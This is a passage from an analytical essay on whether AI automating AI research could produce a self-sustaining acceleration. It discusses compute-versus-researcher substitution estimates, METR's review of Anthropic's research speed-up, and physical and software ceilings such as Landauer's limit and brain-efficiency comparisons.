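They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. σ is high if companies buy proportionally much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper. This method gave a σ of 2.58, so researchers could largely replace compute. A second version instead used as its input the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable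 from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls tenfold and the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on compute seems to be switching to a cheaper input in the first version, but paying more and more for something people can't replace in the second. More efficient algorithms don't help in the second version because they make training compute and research compute more effective by the same factor.

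The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first result is also fragile, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

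Researchers can partly avoid the bottleneck by predicting large training runs from small ones, as Kaplan and Hoffmann did with their scaling laws. If a run one-thousandth the size gives equally useful information, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. But a fixed advantage only raises the ceiling on research effort. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

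Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experimental compute to research teams. Using AI labour would be cheaper than moving people around, and asking managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. But a doubling may be too small to distinguish between high and low values of σ. In the formula above, doubling the researchers raises effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, a difference that noisy research results could easily hide. Ten times the researchers would produce 4.3 times the effort if σ is 2 and 1.8 times if σ is 0.5. That increase would be hard to arrange with people but feasible with AI agents. The teams would also have to improve models of several sizes, to show whether experiments need to grow with the models.

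### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements may help only in large training runs. The Transformer improves large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that pre-training algorithms had improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 8 and almost 100.

Economists usually assume that algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T affect capability only through their product, so that more of one can always replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues regard Gundlach's evidence against this as conclusive. As an extreme alternative, they consider

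capability = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows too. A company with a fixed stock of chips could then keep discovering better algorithms that it couldn't use. How close reality is to this extreme is unknown, but any dependence on scale means that past progress overstates what software alone could do.

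Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If so, outsiders have attributed to compute some gains that came from algorithms, and r may be higher than they think.

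This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, since 10²⁶ operations is about 170 times as many as Chinchilla needed, and the same algorithms might have helped less at a smaller scale. It also doesn't remove the bottleneck in experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits a company that uses most of its compute for experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

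For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

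| Analysis | New pace relative to the old one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | about 2 |

The figure is lower when other developers' models are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

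METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate is even less certain than the speed-up itself. It implies that the pace would have risen from 1 to only 1.2 without AI, instead of to 2. The ratio of 2 to 1.2 is about 1.7, which matches the factor that the AI Futures Project uses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, so the effect of AI may be recent. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

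Outsiders can check little of this because of the redactions, which Anthropic says protect information that could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published case also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and was otherwise unchanged. Salvaggio says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models.

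Anthropic's own estimates were already close to METR's. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

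Anthropic's other internal measures are harder to interpret. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues cite another Anthropic measurement, in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Benzinga (2026) reported from the August document that the company's most concrete tests of research tasks have begun to saturate, so they no longer measure all the improvements in its models.

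### Time horizons and assigned tasks

METR's time horizon avoids some of this saturation because evaluators can keep adding longer tasks. METR added harder tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. However, the horizon measures what a model can do alone on a given task, not how much it speeds up a company's research.

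METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these make it harder to estimate from the 27-hour figure what share of research AI can take over. A programming task and a search for a good research question can each take a person two days, but models may be able to do only the first.

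OpenAI's November report covers tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. These tasks are closer to real research than a benchmark is, but researchers choose which ones to delegate. The success rate understates progress if they delegate harder tasks as models improve. It also overstates how much of research AI can do if they don't delegate work that agents do badly.

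AI progress could accelerate even if AI remains better at checkable work than at judgement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into research, so AI could accelerate its own progress in programming and mathematics while improving slowly elsewhere. But if major algorithmic advances require research judgement, a shortage of it would weaken this feedback too.

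### Faster progress with a weak loop

AI can double the pace of research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. If a point of capability adds 9% to research effort and r = 1, the feedback loop has 0.56 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If a company then stopped adding staff and compute, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last (taking β as 1), even though AI was still making its researchers much more productive. In recent years companies have kept adding both, with the world's stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold a year and staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year.

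METR's figures do not show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, a 1.7-fold gain spread evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is 3% a point, well below the 15% threshold. If the whole gain came in the last three points, it is 19% a point, which is above the threshold. To tell these cases apart, METR or Anthropic would need comparable estimates for several successive models, along with the staff and compute used to develop each one.

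More capable AI can also bring in money for more chips and data, which improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first, so acceleration could continue even if better algorithms alone were not enough. The second loop is slower because new chips take time to arrive.

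## How far off the outer limits are

If the feedback loop became strong enough to sustain itself, the size of the acceleration would depend on how much room for improvement was left. Some limit must exist, because a fixed stock of chips has finite memory and can run only a finite number of different programs. One of those programs must be the best, but this argument doesn't show how good it is.

### Six kinds of ceiling

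In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The highest comes from the limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could not predict every chaotic system, and could lose a game if it started far enough behind. The next comes from the available matter and energy. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow because the reachable volume grows only as the cube of time.

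Other ceilings come from the methods in use. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may perform far below the best program for the same chip. Training data may lack knowledge that is hard to put into words or that depends on context, so even a very intelligent system might be unable to learn some skills. Progress may also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

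An acceleration ends at the first ceiling it can't get past, which could be well below the highest. Ord models this by subtracting a drag g(A) from the growth:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

The drag is negligible at first but eventually catches up with f(A), and growth stops there, even if physics would allow A to go much higher. As with the logistic curve, early measurements could easily miss the drag. It could come from the system getting close to perfect, but also from the system becoming too large or complicated to improve. Two accelerations could therefore end at very different levels, and Ord warns against assuming that either would end in perfect rationality.

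### Software and the human brain

Estimates of how much room for improvement remains usually use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the computation needed to reach the same ability. An algorithm that needs a tenth as much computation raises effective compute tenfold, or by one order of magnitude.

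Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If an operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns 100,000 times as efficiently, so better software could raise efficiency by at least 5 orders of magnitude. The note estimates that improving on the brain would add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

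The figure for GPT-6 now looks much too high. 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI pre-trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, 100,000 GPUs would do about 10²⁷ operations in three months and would need about 32 years to do 10²⁹. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning, although a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more.

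With these figures, the gap to the brain is 2 or 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5. The ceiling is the same, but developers may have already closed part of the gap. Alternatively, the models may still lack abilities that people have, and then it is premature to compare the resources used to train them with those the brain uses.

The estimate for improving on the brain comes from a list in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden.

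| Possible advantage over human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More training data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on the design | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the best human traits | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
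| Communication without language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, the listed gains come to about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some gains may overlap. They say the list involves a fair amount of guesswork.

Only the row with the widest range is based on a detailed calculation. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but, at one data point per second, receives only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need two million times as many. Applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain suggests that a network with a better balance of parameters and data could reach the same loss with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

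Under the same law, that network would have about 250 million parameters and be trained on 8 billion tokens. Language models of roughly that size existed in 2019 and fell far short of an adult's abilities. So either the brain learns far more from each data point than the law predicts, or a second of experience contains much more than a token. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a different law. Without this row, the list still gives about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude, but every entry is little more than an informed guess.

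### Chips and Landauer's limit

The limits of chips rest on better-established physics. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of energy as heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule can pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Chips erase bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which of the three other pairs of inputs produced it.

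An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips now perform about 10¹³ per joule, so their efficiency has room to improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

That may be optimistic, because a bit at the Landauer minimum would be unreliable. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much energy to store a bit reliably. If that applied to every erased bit, the room for improvement would shrink to 4.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude.

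Ho and colleagues mainly estimate how energy-efficient CMOS chips, the present kind, can become. They add up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them. Even an ideal chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. It would also lose energy in its wires, whose capacitance per unit of length has hardly fallen since 2007. Combining the ranges for all these quantities, they arrive at a limit about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, with a standard deviation of a factor of 5 in either direction. Chips have recently doubled their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years at that pace.

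*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way past Landauer's limit. A reversible chip keeps enough information to reconstruct each operation's inputs from its outputs. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible computing because it would require substantially redesigning chips.

More chips would also help. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would be a gain of about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

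| What AI improves | Room in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 |
| The same, plus chip production with energy captured on Earth | 23 |
| The same, with all of the Sun's energy | 32 |

### The size of a software-only acceleration

Davidson and Houlden model software progress on a fixed stock of chips, starting when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that training such an AI would take 10²⁸ operations, and allow for this being 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Adding the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude from the list gives 6 to 16 in total. If 10²⁶ operations were enough, the gap with human learning would be 2 orders of magnitude and the total would be 6 to 12.

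Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 6 to 16 orders of magnitude correspond to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. If the ceiling were 6 orders of magnitude away, software alone could not produce ten years' worth of progress, however fast the research went.

The ceiling also affects the pace of progress long before software reaches it. In the model, the return to research effort, r, starts at r₀, falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software, and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress speeds up only while r is above 1, so the acceleration ends after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the starting level and the ceiling. The table applies this to a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, using median values for the model's other inputs.

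| Starting r | Orders of magnitude before progress slows | Peak pace relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 (median) | 1.8 | about 1.3 times |
| 2.4 | 6.4 | over 50 times |
| 3.6 (highest value used) | 7.9 | over 800 times |

In the model's median case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump to 8 times the recent pace of software progress, when AI takes over the research. Feedback then adds only about 30%. Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% probability that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% probability that it would compress more than ten. Compressing thirty years into one would take about 30 orders of magnitude of software gains or a new paradigm.

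One reason for doubt is that nobody has seen efficiency gains this large. The largest that Davidson and Houlden found was 2 orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model equivalent to GPT-2. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software-only acceleration would last more than one order of magnitude.

Some of the gains may also require more chips, because many algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this counts against a software-only acceleration but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the measured gain should be available without more chips. This argument helps with estimates of r, but it doesn't show how many of the 12 orders of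 magnitude are available at a fixed scale.

### From effective compute to ability

Even a very large increase in effective compute might not improve every ability. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Ord doubts that unlimited computation would be enough for present systems to excel at tasks where no program can grade the output. If Ord is right, effective compute could rise by 12 orders of magnitude while judgement about research barely improves.

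But people learn such judgement with perhaps 10²⁴ operations and no automatic grader, so some learning method must be able to produce it. The objection is thus stronger against present training methods than against better software in general. However, people acquire much of this judgement by seeing how their decisions turn out over years, and an AI might need similar experience.

Chaos sets a different kind of limit, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a million times as accurately would extend the forecast by only 20 doublings, or 40 days, and that accuracy would have to come from better instruments. Other intelligent agents can be hard to predict too. Both limit what even a perfect reasoner could foresee, but they matter less for the self-improvement loop, because the results of training runs follow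 fairly smooth scaling laws.

The need for experiments affects the loop more directly. An experiment with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, so identifying the right hypothesis among a million equally likely ones takes at least 20 experiments, however intelligent the researcher is. If each takes a month and depends on the result of the last, the work takes 20 months. A researcher who can design all 20 in advance and run them in parallel needs only one month. A better researcher may also rule out most of the hypotheses from existing data. Intelligence can therefore save a lot of time, but it can't shorten the experiments themselves.

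### Room below the ceiling

Even if these limits are close, they could leave room for large changes. The low end of Davidson and Houlden's range is six orders of magnitude. They cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a gain of that size might let a company run about 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

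A ceiling only three orders of magnitude away would still allow about three years of progress at the recent pace, which is how long it took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.
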